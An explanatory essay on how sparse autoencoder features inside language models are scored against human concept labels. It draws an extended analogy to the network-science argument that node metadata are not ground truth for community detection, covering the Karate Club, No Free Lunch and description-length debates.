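# When human labels misjudge features discovered inside AI models

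## Features inside a model and the scores that compare them with human labels

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. One of its main techniques splits a network's internal activity into many separate parts, called features. To evaluate a split, researchers often compare its features with categories that people have labelled, such as sentences in French, biographies of nurses, or photographs of birds with striped bellies. They rate the split higher the more closely its features match the labels.

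Scoring features against human labels assumes that the properties a network represents resemble the categories in the labels. Sometimes they don't, so a low score can mean either that the decomposition is faulty or that the labels don't match what the network represents. Researchers rely on labels largely because they lack a better check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts from the problem that nobody knows the "true features" of a large language model, so there is no way to look up whether a method has found them.

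### Activations, neurons and directions

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Just as a list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, a list of two thousand can be treated as a point in a space of two thousand dimensions, where ideas such as direction and angle work the same way.

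The simplest way to interpret an activation would be to look at its numbers one at a time. Each position in the list is a neuron, and early researchers did find neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Many other neurons had no such clear meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers usually call such neurons polysemantic.

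Part of the explanation is geometry. One can describe the same place in a city by how far north and east it lies, or by how far along and across a slanting avenue. Similarly, a model can store a property along a slanted direction that involves many neurons at once. Another part may be crowding. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so each neuron has to help represent several properties. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every property.

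Either way, it makes more sense to study directions than individual neurons. On this view, an activation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

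A dictionary is a set of directions from which one can rebuild a model's activations, using only a few directions for any one input. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns a dictionary without seeing any labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths h, one for each unit, or latent. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. The basic version, in a lightly simplified form of the notation that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use for their suite of SAE tests, is:

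h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and the columns of D are the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is inactive unless its input is large enough. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so training would have no slope to follow. Designers usually fix the length of each column of D at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

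For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes x₁ − x₂ for latent 1, x₂ − 2x₁ for latent 2 and x₁ + x₂ − 2 for latent 3, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder's offset is zero.

| Input | Activation | Latent strengths | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary French text | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
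| Contract in English | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Contract in French | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Another contract in French | (3, 3) | (0, 0, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) |

In the last row, the copy is slightly off. The squared error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.40, for a loss of 0.80. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average loss over a large body of text, which was 500 million tokens for SAEBench. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained have between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 to be active on a given token.

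The activation (3, 4) in the third row is exactly 5 times the third direction, but it is also exactly 3 times the first ("French") plus 4 times the second ("contract"). The penalty favours latent 3 because it needs a total strength of 5, while the pair needs 7. That doesn't prove that the model itself represents French contracts as a single concept. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

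### Features and concepts

The names "French" and "contract" in the toy case came from outside the SAE. The loss doesn't use them, so an SAE can learn a direction that no one has a name for.

Researchers have not settled on terms for this difference. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that need not have a natural human description, and they reserve "feature" for representations that correspond to something humans can interpret. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, instead include human understanding in their definition of a concept. Here, a feature is a property the model represents internally, whether or not anyone can name it. A concept is something a person can name, and a concept label is a human annotation that records whether a concept applies to a given input. In these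 terms, Barez and colleagues' point is that a model may have a coherent, reusable feature for which people have no word. They add that such features have barely been explored, because most researchers study what humans readily understand.

The distinction also matters for the neuron for lipstick and wild boars. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept in its own right, and conclude that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. Inputs that seem unrelated to an English speaker could share a single visual pattern that English does not name, or they could in fact be unrelated.

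### Scores that start from a label

The most direct way to compare a latent with a label is to treat the latent as a detector. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models, counting a latent as "on" whenever its strength is above zero. Precision is the share of inputs with the latent on that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled inputs that switch the latent on. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are. For example, suppose a collection contains 100 French sentences, and a latent switches on for 50 sentences, 40 of them French. As a detector of French, the latent has a precision of 40/50 = 0.8, a recall of 40/100 = 0.4 and an F1 of about 0.53.

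Researchers usually compute F1 for every latent against a label and keep the highest score. With thousands of candidates, some will match by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. Matching a label to a single latent also works poorly when several latents share a concept, as in the toy dictionary. Latent 1 does not activate on French contracts, which lowers its recall for the label "French", although latents 1 and 3 together cover it. Klotz and colleagues note that an SAE may divide "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, so they match each label with a small group of latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, computes the same detector scores against known true features instead of human labels.

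Sparse probing can use several latents at once. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues find the k latents whose average strength differs most between inputs with and without the label. They train a simple classifier on only those k latents and measure its accuracy on new inputs. They run 35 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as language, profession and sentiment, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent holds most of the information the classifier needs.

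Another kind of score compares directions and ignores when latents fire. Researchers first derive a direction from labelled examples, either by training a linear classifier to separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it or, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) notes that such supervised methods require somebody to collect the labels and name the concept beforehand. The score is the cosine of the angle between the supervised direction and a latent's direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares several supervised directions with one another, treats two directions as the same up to scale if their cosine is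 near 1 and as different if it is well below 1. If the supervised direction for "French" were (1, 0), latent 3 in the toy dictionary would have a cosine of 0.6 with it.

Two further scores in SAEBench depend on ablation, setting chosen latents to zero and measuring the effect. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies of professors and nurses in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier picks up gender along with profession. They then ablate the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced sample. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, with the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone as the ceiling. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.90, the score is 0.5.

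Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to many classes. Karvonen and colleagues train one classifier for each of several professions, then ablate the latents most relevant to one of them, such as dentists. If the dentist classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the gap is 17 points. The TPP score is the average of these gaps across professions. An SAE gets a higher score on both measures when it keeps labelled concepts in separate groups of latents, but Chanin's audit found both scores unreliable at their standard settings.

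RAVEL, a test devised by Huang and colleagues and included in SAEBench, intervenes on the language model as it runs. The experimenter copies the strengths of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the model complete some sentences. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Half of the score measures whether the intended attribute changed, and the other half measures whether the remaining attributes stayed the same. The human labels are less obvious here than in a precision score, but the test still starts with a human list of attributes (country, continent and language for cities) and measures whether the latents can be separated along those lines.

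### Scores without a list of labels

Automated interpretability does not use a fixed list of concepts. In the SAEBench version, a language model looks at passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model acting as judge then receives the description and 14 shuffled passages, ten drawn at random and four chosen because the latent fires on them, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Feldhus and Kopf find this open vocabulary attractive because tests with a fixed set of concepts can miss whatever is new in a model.

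The method still depends on human vocabulary, because the judge learns about the latent only from a sentence of ordinary language. If a latent follows an exact rule that no short phrase can express, the description will be vague, the judge will guess, and the score will fall. Chanin could not check automated interpretability against an artificial dictionary whose true features were all known, because those features had no names to put in a description. Bills and colleagues applied an early version of the method to the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Mixed neurons could explain that result, but so could poor descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models often produce overly broad descriptions.

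Reconstruction error can be computed without labels or descriptions. It measures the difference between an activation and the SAE's copy of it, number by number. A related measure, loss recovered, puts the copy back into the language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 0 matches the model's performance with the activation deleted, and 1 matches its original performance. An SAE can do well on both measures even if nobody can name its latents, or if the latents explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own latent and copy it perfectly. They therefore treat good reconstruction at a given level of sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, which is why label-based scores remain attractive even though they depend on human categories.

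### What a low score leaves open

Zhang and colleagues found a poor match between latents and human labels. They examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and looked for latents that represented the first letter of a token. For each letter, they chose the most selective latent that still fired on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the latent roughly matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of SAE-letter pairs. The latent for *b*, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". They interpret this as a sign that the SAEs had learned a similar property, roughly "the letter near the start", and show in support that the latents favour tokens with the letter in second place.

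Without that extra observation, the 5% could have had several very different explanations. The labels might have had nothing to do with the structure of the activations. Labels and latents might have captured different real aspects of the same data, as Zhang and colleagues believe. There might have been no structure of the kind they were looking for. Or the model might have represented first letters cleanly, and the SAEs might have missed it. Network scientists face the same ambiguity when the groups they find in a network's links don't match the recorded attributes of its members.

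Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which latents align with concepts humans understand, so by that definition a low score does show low interpretability, though not that the latents misdescribe the model. The open questions are which of the four explanations accounts for a given mismatch and what evidence besides the score could settle it.

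## Why node metadata are not the true communities of a network

A network consists of nodes and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. Community detection divides the nodes into groups using only the links. Most methods look for groups with many links inside and few links between them. Some also look for other patterns, such as a small core with links to everyone else. In general, a community is a set of nodes with a similar pattern of links.

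To test a community detection method, researchers need networks whose communities they already know. They can make one by assigning nodes to groups, then placing links at random with a higher probability within groups than between them. These planted groups are the ground truth because they set the probability of each link.

Real networks have no planted groups, so researchers instead use metadata, which are recorded attributes of the nodes, such as a student's graduation year or a product's category. In *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth*, Yang and Leskovec (2012) gathered 230 networks whose nodes had stated group memberships. They called those memberships ground truth and used them to evaluate 13 definitions of a community. Metadata play the same role here as concept labels do in tests of SAEs.

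### How poorly the two agree

Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, checked whether detected communities match metadata. They ran eleven methods on various networks and scored the agreement from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agreement was highest on an artificial network with planted groups, and fairly high on four small real networks that researchers had long used for testing. On large networks, such as those of Flickr and LiveJournal users, it rarely rose above 0.3 and sometimes fell below 0.1. These scores are on the high side, because many methods return several divisions and Hric and colleagues kept the one that best matched the metadata.

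Hric and colleagues tested whether the methods had searched badly and missed better divisions, using a map of the internet whose metadata were countries. They measured modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. The division into countries had a modularity of 0.38, while a method that maximises modularity found divisions with 0.51 and 0.52, so the method had done better than the metadata by its own criterion. Results also depended more on the network than on the method, which is hard to explain if a few bad algorithms were to blame.

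Hric and colleagues concluded that either the methods all relied on a wrong idea of what a community is, or nobody could infer the metadata groups from the links alone. They also warned that researchers who test on the same few small networks may end up tuning their methods to those networks' metadata.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, which appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2017, turned this worry into a general argument. When detected communities don't match the metadata, they see four possible explanations:

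- **Irrelevant labels.** The metadata have nothing to do with the links. Errors in the records can cause this. In one popular network of American college football games, for example, the teams' conference labels came from a different season than the games.
- **Different structure.** The metadata and the communities capture different real aspects of the network.
- **No structure.** The links are random, or there are too few of them for any method to detect the groups.
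- **Failed method.** The communities exist and the algorithm missed them.

According to Peel and colleagues, when the communities a method found did not match the metadata, most researchers assumed that the method had failed. A few critics had considered that the network might have no communities, but hardly anyone had considered that the labels might be irrelevant or might reflect a different structure. That may have biased the literature, because a method that found something real but unlabelled would have looked like a bad method. Peel and colleagues also devised a statistical test for each of the two neglected explanations.

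### The stochastic blockmodel

The main example uses the stochastic blockmodel, a model for generating networks. Every node belongs to a group, and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. To find communities in an existing network, researchers look for the grouping that makes the observed links most probable.

This basic version has a weakness. All members of a group have the same expected number of links, whereas in real networks a few nodes usually have far more links than the rest. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, therefore gave each node its own parameter for how many links it tends to have. They called the result the degree-corrected blockmodel, since a node's degree is its number of links. Leaving out constants, the log-likelihoods of a division are:

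plain: L = Σ m_rs log( m_rs / (n_r n_s) )

degree-corrected: L = Σ m_rs log( m_rs / (κ_r κ_s) )

The sums run over all ordered pairs of groups r and s. Here m_rs is the number of links between the two groups, with links inside a group counted twice, n_r is the number of nodes in group r, and κ_r is the sum of those nodes' degrees. Replacing n with κ is the only change, but it can reverse the ranking of two divisions.

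Imagine two clubs of nine people. In each club, a leader has links to eight followers, and there are two further links among the followers. One more link joins the two leaders. We could divide these 18 people by club, or we could put the two leaders in one group and all 16 followers in the other. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Division | Plain blockmodel | Degree-corrected blockmodel |
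|---|---|---|
| By club | −64.7 | −135.9 |
| Leaders and followers | −51.3 | −149.9 |

Higher (less negative) scores are better, and only scores in the same column are comparable. The plain model assumes that all members of a group have the same expected number of links. A club that mixes a leader with nine links and followers with one or two violates this assumption, so the division into leaders and followers scores higher. The degree-corrected model accounts for the leaders' many links through their individual parameters. The remaining pattern is that the clubs have few links between them, which is why this model gives the division by club the better score.

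### Zachary's Karate Club

The same reversal occurs in the field's best-known network. In the early 1970s, Wayne Zachary studied a university karate club and recorded which members interacted outside classes and meetings. The standard version of his network has 34 members and 78 links. During the study, a dispute over the price of lessons divided the club into two factions, one around the instructor and one around the president, and the club eventually split. Researchers have used the faction each member joined as the ground truth ever since.

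Peel and colleagues computed the likelihood of many two-group divisions under the plain blockmodel and plotted them as a landscape in which similar divisions lie close together and height represents likelihood. The landscape has two peaks, a lower one for the split into factions and a higher one for a division between leaders and followers. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011) had reported the same two solutions. Its higher-likelihood division puts five well-connected members, including both the instructor and the president, in one group and everyone else in the other. Under the degree-corrected model, the split into factions has the higher likelihood.

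The degree-corrected model is clearly better when judged by the faction labels. But Peel and colleagues point out that if Zachary had recorded only who the club's four officers were, the plain model might have done better, even though the network and the process behind it would be the same. Similarly, researchers studying high-school friendships can compare the communities with the students' grade or with their race.

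Researchers have tried to determine which model is right for the Karate Club without using the factions, with mixed results. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) describes a statistical test by Yan and colleagues, who found too little evidence to prefer the degree-corrected model. *Community detection for interaction networks* (2015) disputes Karrer and Newman's statement that the plain model "fails" on this network. Karrer and Newman had fitted the plain model to a simplified version of the data, and degree correction improved the match only by adding a parameter for each of the 34 members.

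*Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (Arthur, 2026) compares divisions by description length, the number of bits needed to write down both the groups and the network. A shorter description counts as a better account. The best fit of the degree-corrected model has no communities, while the leader–follower split and a two-community split have similar description lengths.

There is also some evidence that both divisions are real. *Entrograms and coarse graining of dynamics on complex networks* (2017) examined how well different divisions of the club summarise a process that moves along its links. The factions and a split between a well-connected core and a periphery both captured relevant features of the process, though the factions gave the more predictable summary. This is more consistent with a method finding different structure than with a method failing. *Bayesian Community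 Detection* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion. Its two-group results looked nothing like the two factions, but it argues that there is no reason to expect the factions to be communities in the blockmodel's sense. With four groups, its results matched the factions almost perfectly.

### Person number 9 and the political blogs

Even when a method recovers the factions, it usually gets one member "wrong". Person number 9 had more ties to the president's group and supported the president in the dispute, but joined the instructor's club. He was about to take his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice under the president. (Peel and colleagues say the exam was two weeks away; *Dynamic degree-corrected blockmodels for social networks* (2017) says three.)

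Zachary recorded two attributes for each member: which side they supported and which club they joined. Researchers kept only the second. An algorithm that places Person number 9 with the president is therefore wrong about the club he joined but right about the side he supported. The links reflect his friendships, so there is little reason to expect them to reveal his exam date.

A good match between groups and labels can also mislead. Adamic and Glance collected 1,490 American political blogs around the 2004 election and labelled each one liberal or conservative. When researchers ask for two groups, the degree-corrected blockmodel recovers these labels well, unlike the plain one. Many took recovering the labels as a sign of a good method. Yet the 2019 review notes that a nested blockmodel, which also sorts groups into larger groups, finds 20 groups beneath the two camps. Peel and colleagues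 agree that subdividing the camps describes the network better. They think researchers overlooked the smaller groups partly because the labels fitted a simple story. A method that found all 20 groups would have scored worse against the two labels than one that stopped at two.

### What a metadata score measures

Peel and colleagues write T for the true division that helped generate the network, M for the metadata, and C for the communities that a method detects. The distance d between two divisions is zero when they are identical. Researchers want to know d(C,T), the method's error, but in a real network they don't know T, so they measure d(M,C) instead. However, d(M,C) also depends on d(M,T), how far the metadata are from T.

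Suppose d counts the members who would have to change groups to turn one division into the other, and suppose M and C differ by 12 of the club's 34 members. Perhaps the metadata are exactly right and the method has misplaced 12 people. Perhaps the method is exactly right and the metadata are off by 12. Or each could be off by six, with no overlap in their errors. All that follows is that the two errors add up to at least 12:

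d(M,C) ≤ d(M,T) + d(C,T)

A perfect match between the metadata M and the detected communities C doesn't prove that the communities are the true ones, either. If the distance between them, d(M,C), is zero, both are equally far from the truth, but they could both be far from it.

Testing a method on more networks won't separate the two errors, because each result still combines them. A method can also come first in such a comparison because it shares the bias of whoever chose the metadata. Peel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should not use metadata as a benchmark for comparing methods. They still see metadata as useful for studying a network, because a match suggests that the recorded attribute is related to how the links formed.

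### Theorem 1: one network, many possible origins

We cannot, in general, find T from the links alone (Theorem 1), because for any given network, more than one combination of a true division and a generating process could have produced it.

The proof uses two extreme cases. In the first, all the nodes belong to one group, and a random process links each pair with some probability between 0 and 1. This process can produce any network, although usually with a tiny probability. In the second, every node has its own group, and the process specifies exactly how many links run between each pair of groups. This process can produce the same network with certainty, so one network can come from two different true divisions.

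For example, suppose the only links among three people, Ann, Ben and Cai, are between Ann and Ben and between Ben and Cai. If p is one half, the first process produces this pattern with probability 1/8. The second produces it every time, because the instructions contain the whole pattern.

Peel and colleagues admit that these cases are not very interesting in practice, and offer the Karate Club network as a realistic example. Its links could have come from a plain blockmodel with leaders and followers or from a degree-corrected blockmodel with two factions.

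The theorem does not make all these origins equally believable. Peel and colleagues write that any division "may plausibly" have generated a given network, but the proof only establishes that it *could* have. A process that lists every link in advance explains nothing, and criteria such as description length can penalise it. The theorem does exclude a method that recovers the truth from links alone, with no assumptions about how the network formed.

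### Theorem 3: No Free Lunch

Theorem 3 rules out a method that works best everywhere, because every method has the same accuracy when averaged over all possible community detection problems. A "problem" here is any network paired with any division of its nodes as the correct answer. Wolpert proved a similar result for supervised learning in 1996, known as a No Free Lunch theorem.

The result depends on how one measures accuracy. A popular score called normalised mutual information, for example, favours some answers over others. Three nodes can be divided in five ways: all together, all separate, or two together and one apart, which can happen in three ways. Averaged over these five possible truths, a method that ignores the network and always answers "all separate" scores 0.66, while one that always answers "all together" scores only 0.20.

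Adjusted mutual information corrects for agreement by chance. If a method always pairs Ann with Ben in a network of three people, it scores 1 when that pairing is correct, −0.5 when either of the other two pairings is correct, and 0 when all three people belong together or all are separate. Its average over the five possible divisions is 0. Peel and colleagues proved that the average is 0 for every answer except "all together" and "all separate", however many nodes the network has.

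The set of all possible problems pairs each network equally often with every possible division as the correct answer. A method's average score on a given network is therefore the same whatever division it returns. This makes the total score across all networks the same for every method, including methods that don't use the links.

McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019), in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, noticed that the two exceptions make the theorem only approximately true. A method that always gives one of those two answers can gain an advantage equal to one divided by the number of possible divisions, which is 1/5 for three nodes but less than 1/100,000 for ten. They adjusted the chance correction to make the theorem exact, but conceded that this was arguably pedantic.

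Peel and colleagues think community detection is still worthwhile despite the theorem. For a restricted set of problems, such as networks of interacting genes, one method can be better than another. They advise matching a method's assumptions to the process that probably created the network. But they believe any such advantage comes with worse performance on other problems. Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, likewise infer that every method must perform worse on some inputs to perform better on others.

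### The dispute over the average

The network scientist Tiago Peixoto accepts the proof but rejects this inference. In *No free lunch in community detection?* (Peixoto, 2021), he points out that giving equal weight to every pairing of a network and a division into groups is a strong assumption. It amounts to flipping a coin for every possible link, then choosing the "correct" groups at random, regardless of the links. A typical problem of this kind with 100 nodes has 72 groups, all unrelated to the network.

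When a network's groups are unrelated to its links, no method can find the groups better than by guessing. All methods do equally badly on these problems, so a method can do well on other problems without doing worse on these. As networks grow, the share of problems in which the groups are related to the links approaches zero. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) raises the same objection to Wolpert's theorem, noting that most possible datasets are random noise, from which learning is impossible.

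Peel and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected real problems to be a non-uniform selection, but thought this would help little in practice unless we knew which problems to exclude. Peixoto answers that we do know, whatever the field. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, so one can always describe it with 4,950 yes-or-no answers about which pairs are linked. Groups carry information about the links if knowing them allows a shorter description, and if no description can use the groups to save any bits, there is no community structure to find.

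This still leaves many kinds of structure, and a method designed for one may do badly on another. Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, argue that a flexible method can cover many of them with only a slightly longer description of the network, a trade-off they call a "cheap lunch". If we combine 1,024 models of how networks form and give each the same weight, the combination needs at most ten more bits to describe the network than the right model alone, because ten bits are enough to pick one model out of 1,024.

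They tested the idea by comparing modularity maximisation with the nested blockmodel, a more general method. They found that the ideal networks for modularity maximisation have strong communities of equal size and density, and both methods recovered the groups in these networks perfectly. On networks generated by the nested blockmodel, the accuracy of modularity maximisation fell towards zero, while the nested blockmodel did much better, though not perfectly.

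Peixoto and Kirkley then compared methods on 509 real networks. Peixoto reports in a later summary, *Hidden models and latent compression in community detection* (Peixoto, 2024), that blockmodel methods gave shorter descriptions than modularity maximisation for 96% of the networks. They gave shorter descriptions than Infomap, a popular method based on random walks, for 97%. For 38% of the networks, Infomap's description was longer than that of a model in which all links are random. The comparison favours blockmodels in one way, since they look for short descriptions and the other two methods don't. But the approximations that Peixoto and Kirkley used slightly favoured the other two.

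Theorem 3 is therefore a weak reason to doubt that some methods are better than others on real networks. Peixoto still concludes from it that researchers should state their method's assumptions openly. But the case against metadata does not depend on the theorem, because d(M,C) mixes two errors regardless of how methods perform on average. Peixoto and Kirkley recommend description length partly because researchers can use it to compare methods without "ground truth" labels.

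In more recent work, Arthur departs from both sides by giving up the search for a single correct division. A researcher first specifies a pattern of interest, such as two factions or a core and a periphery, and a type of random network to compare against. An algorithm finds the division of the real network that best fits the pattern, then does the same for many random networks. If the real network fits much better than the random ones, it has structure that the random model can't explain. A researcher can therefore test separately whether the Karate Club has factions and whether it has a core of leaders.

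## What could make a decomposition of a model's activations correct

To apply Peel and colleagues' argument to a language model, we need a counterpart for each of its parts:

| Network | Model |
|---|---|
| Links between nodes | Activations, and the computation that produces and uses them |
| Metadata, such as a member's faction | Concept labels, such as "French" |
| Communities that a method detects | Latents that an SAE learns |
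| The true division behind the links | The features the model represents |

The main premises still hold. An SAE uses only the activations, and people write concept labels for their own reasons, without knowing how the model works. Nobody knows a real model's features, so a label-based score, like a metadata score, combines the labels' error in matching those features with the latents' error in matching them. Theorem 1 also has a rough counterpart, because more than one dictionary can rebuild the same activations. For example, the toy dictionary could still rebuild every activation in the table without its third latent.

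The four explanations of a mismatch also apply here. The labels are irrelevant if, for example, someone sorted one column of a spreadsheet without the others, so that the sentences ended up with each other's labels. Labels and latents capture different structure if people labelled recipes by country but the latents separate baked dishes from fried ones. There may also be no structure of the kind an SAE looks for. For example, a model might store the days of the week as positions on a circle, with no separate direction for Tuesday. Finally, the method has failed if the model stores "French" and "contract" along separate directions but the SAE has learned only a mixture of the two.

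### Where the analogy is weakest

In Peel and colleagues' examples, each person belongs to exactly one group, so a single division of the Karate Club can't capture both its factions and its split between leaders and followers. Features can overlap, as when a contract in French activates both a latent for "French" and a latent for "contract". The No Free Lunch theorem is about exclusive divisions, so it doesn't apply to features without modification. Overlap also makes it less convincing to explain a mismatch with human labels by saying that the SAE reflects different structure, because an SAE with 65,000 latents has room for the labelled concept as well as the unfamiliar ones.

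Features also vary in degree. A letter can be slightly or very formal, but a label usually records only yes or no. A latent that tracks formality perfectly will still fail to match some labels if it switches on at a different level of formality from the annotators' cutoff.

A bigger difference is that researchers can intervene on a model. Zachary couldn't rerun the karate club without its instructor, but anyone with access to a model can set a latent to zero and run the model again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we only observe the network, we can explain its output by A alone, by B alone or by both, and all three explanations always give the right answer. Choosing the simplest doesn't settle the matter, because A alone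 and B alone are equally simple. But if we set B to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, and the explanation with A alone wrongly predicts 0. Setting A to 1 rules out B alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes.

But the result can depend on how one intervenes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling the same neurons in language models and found that they gave completely conflicting results. One method set the neurons to zero, and the other replaced their values with values from other inputs.

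Some people also want the labelled concept itself. A company that wants to spot medical questions in its chatbot's traffic needs a feature that fires on them. If the dictionary has no such feature, it won't help the company do this, whether because the model divides up the subject differently or because the dictionary's training went wrong.

### Four senses of "correct"

A dictionary might be correct because it matches the process that generated the data. Experimenters can check this directly in a synthetic test such as SynthSAEBench, because they chose the features. A real model's activations depend on both the text and the model, and the features of the text may differ from those the model learned. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, describes a hypothetical language model trained on a large collection of text without Wikipedia. Researchers then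 train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because that helps it compress the activations. The latent corresponds to something real in the text, but the model never encountered Wikipedia in training, so nothing would have led it to develop a direction for that syntax.

In that case, the latent is incorrect in another sense, because it does not correspond to a variable the model computes with. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a two-part test from Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part that represents addition should be active when the model adds, and removing it should leave the model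 unable to add. Barez and colleagues likewise expect that strengthening or suppressing a feature will influence behaviour related to its concept.

This test can reject variables that a model uses but that correspond to nothing in the text. Suppose a model counts how many times it repeats some internal step. It would certainly compute with the counter, but the counter wouldn't activate on any concept in the input, so it would fail the first half of the test. No concept label would match it either. The forum post proposes a test defined without human concepts, in which someone is given five directions from an SAE and five made-up directions with similar properties, and has to tell which are which without the dataset.

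Third, the correct dictionary may be the one that gives the shortest adequate description of the activations. This draws on Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns". As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) summarises it, a pattern is real only if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and giving a glider's position and heading takes far less space than listing every cell at every step. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the idea to language, arguing that grammatical structure can be real even if no built-in circuit in a brain or a neural network corresponds to it.

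*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses description length to choose between SAEs, and reports several cases in which the SAE with the shortest description also had more intuitive features. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar rule for mechanistic explanations in general, but concedes that standard complexity measures model human readers poorly because they assume unlimited computing power.

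The shortest description of a model's activations may not match the process that generated them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, discuss a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours these combinations, as it did in the toy dictionary.

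Which description is shorter depends on the code as well as the data. Suppose that colour and shape always have the same strength as each other, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that each activation consists of 768 numbers. Recording which combination is present takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with either dictionary. The nine-latent description needs one strength per input instead of two, but it also needs three more directions, or 3 × 768 = 2,304 extra numbers. If every number takes up the same space, the nine-latent description is shorter for any dataset with more than 2,304 inputs, even though only six properties generated the data. But a code that used the equality of the two strengths would record only one per input with either dictionary, and the six-latent description would then be shorter for a dataset of any size.

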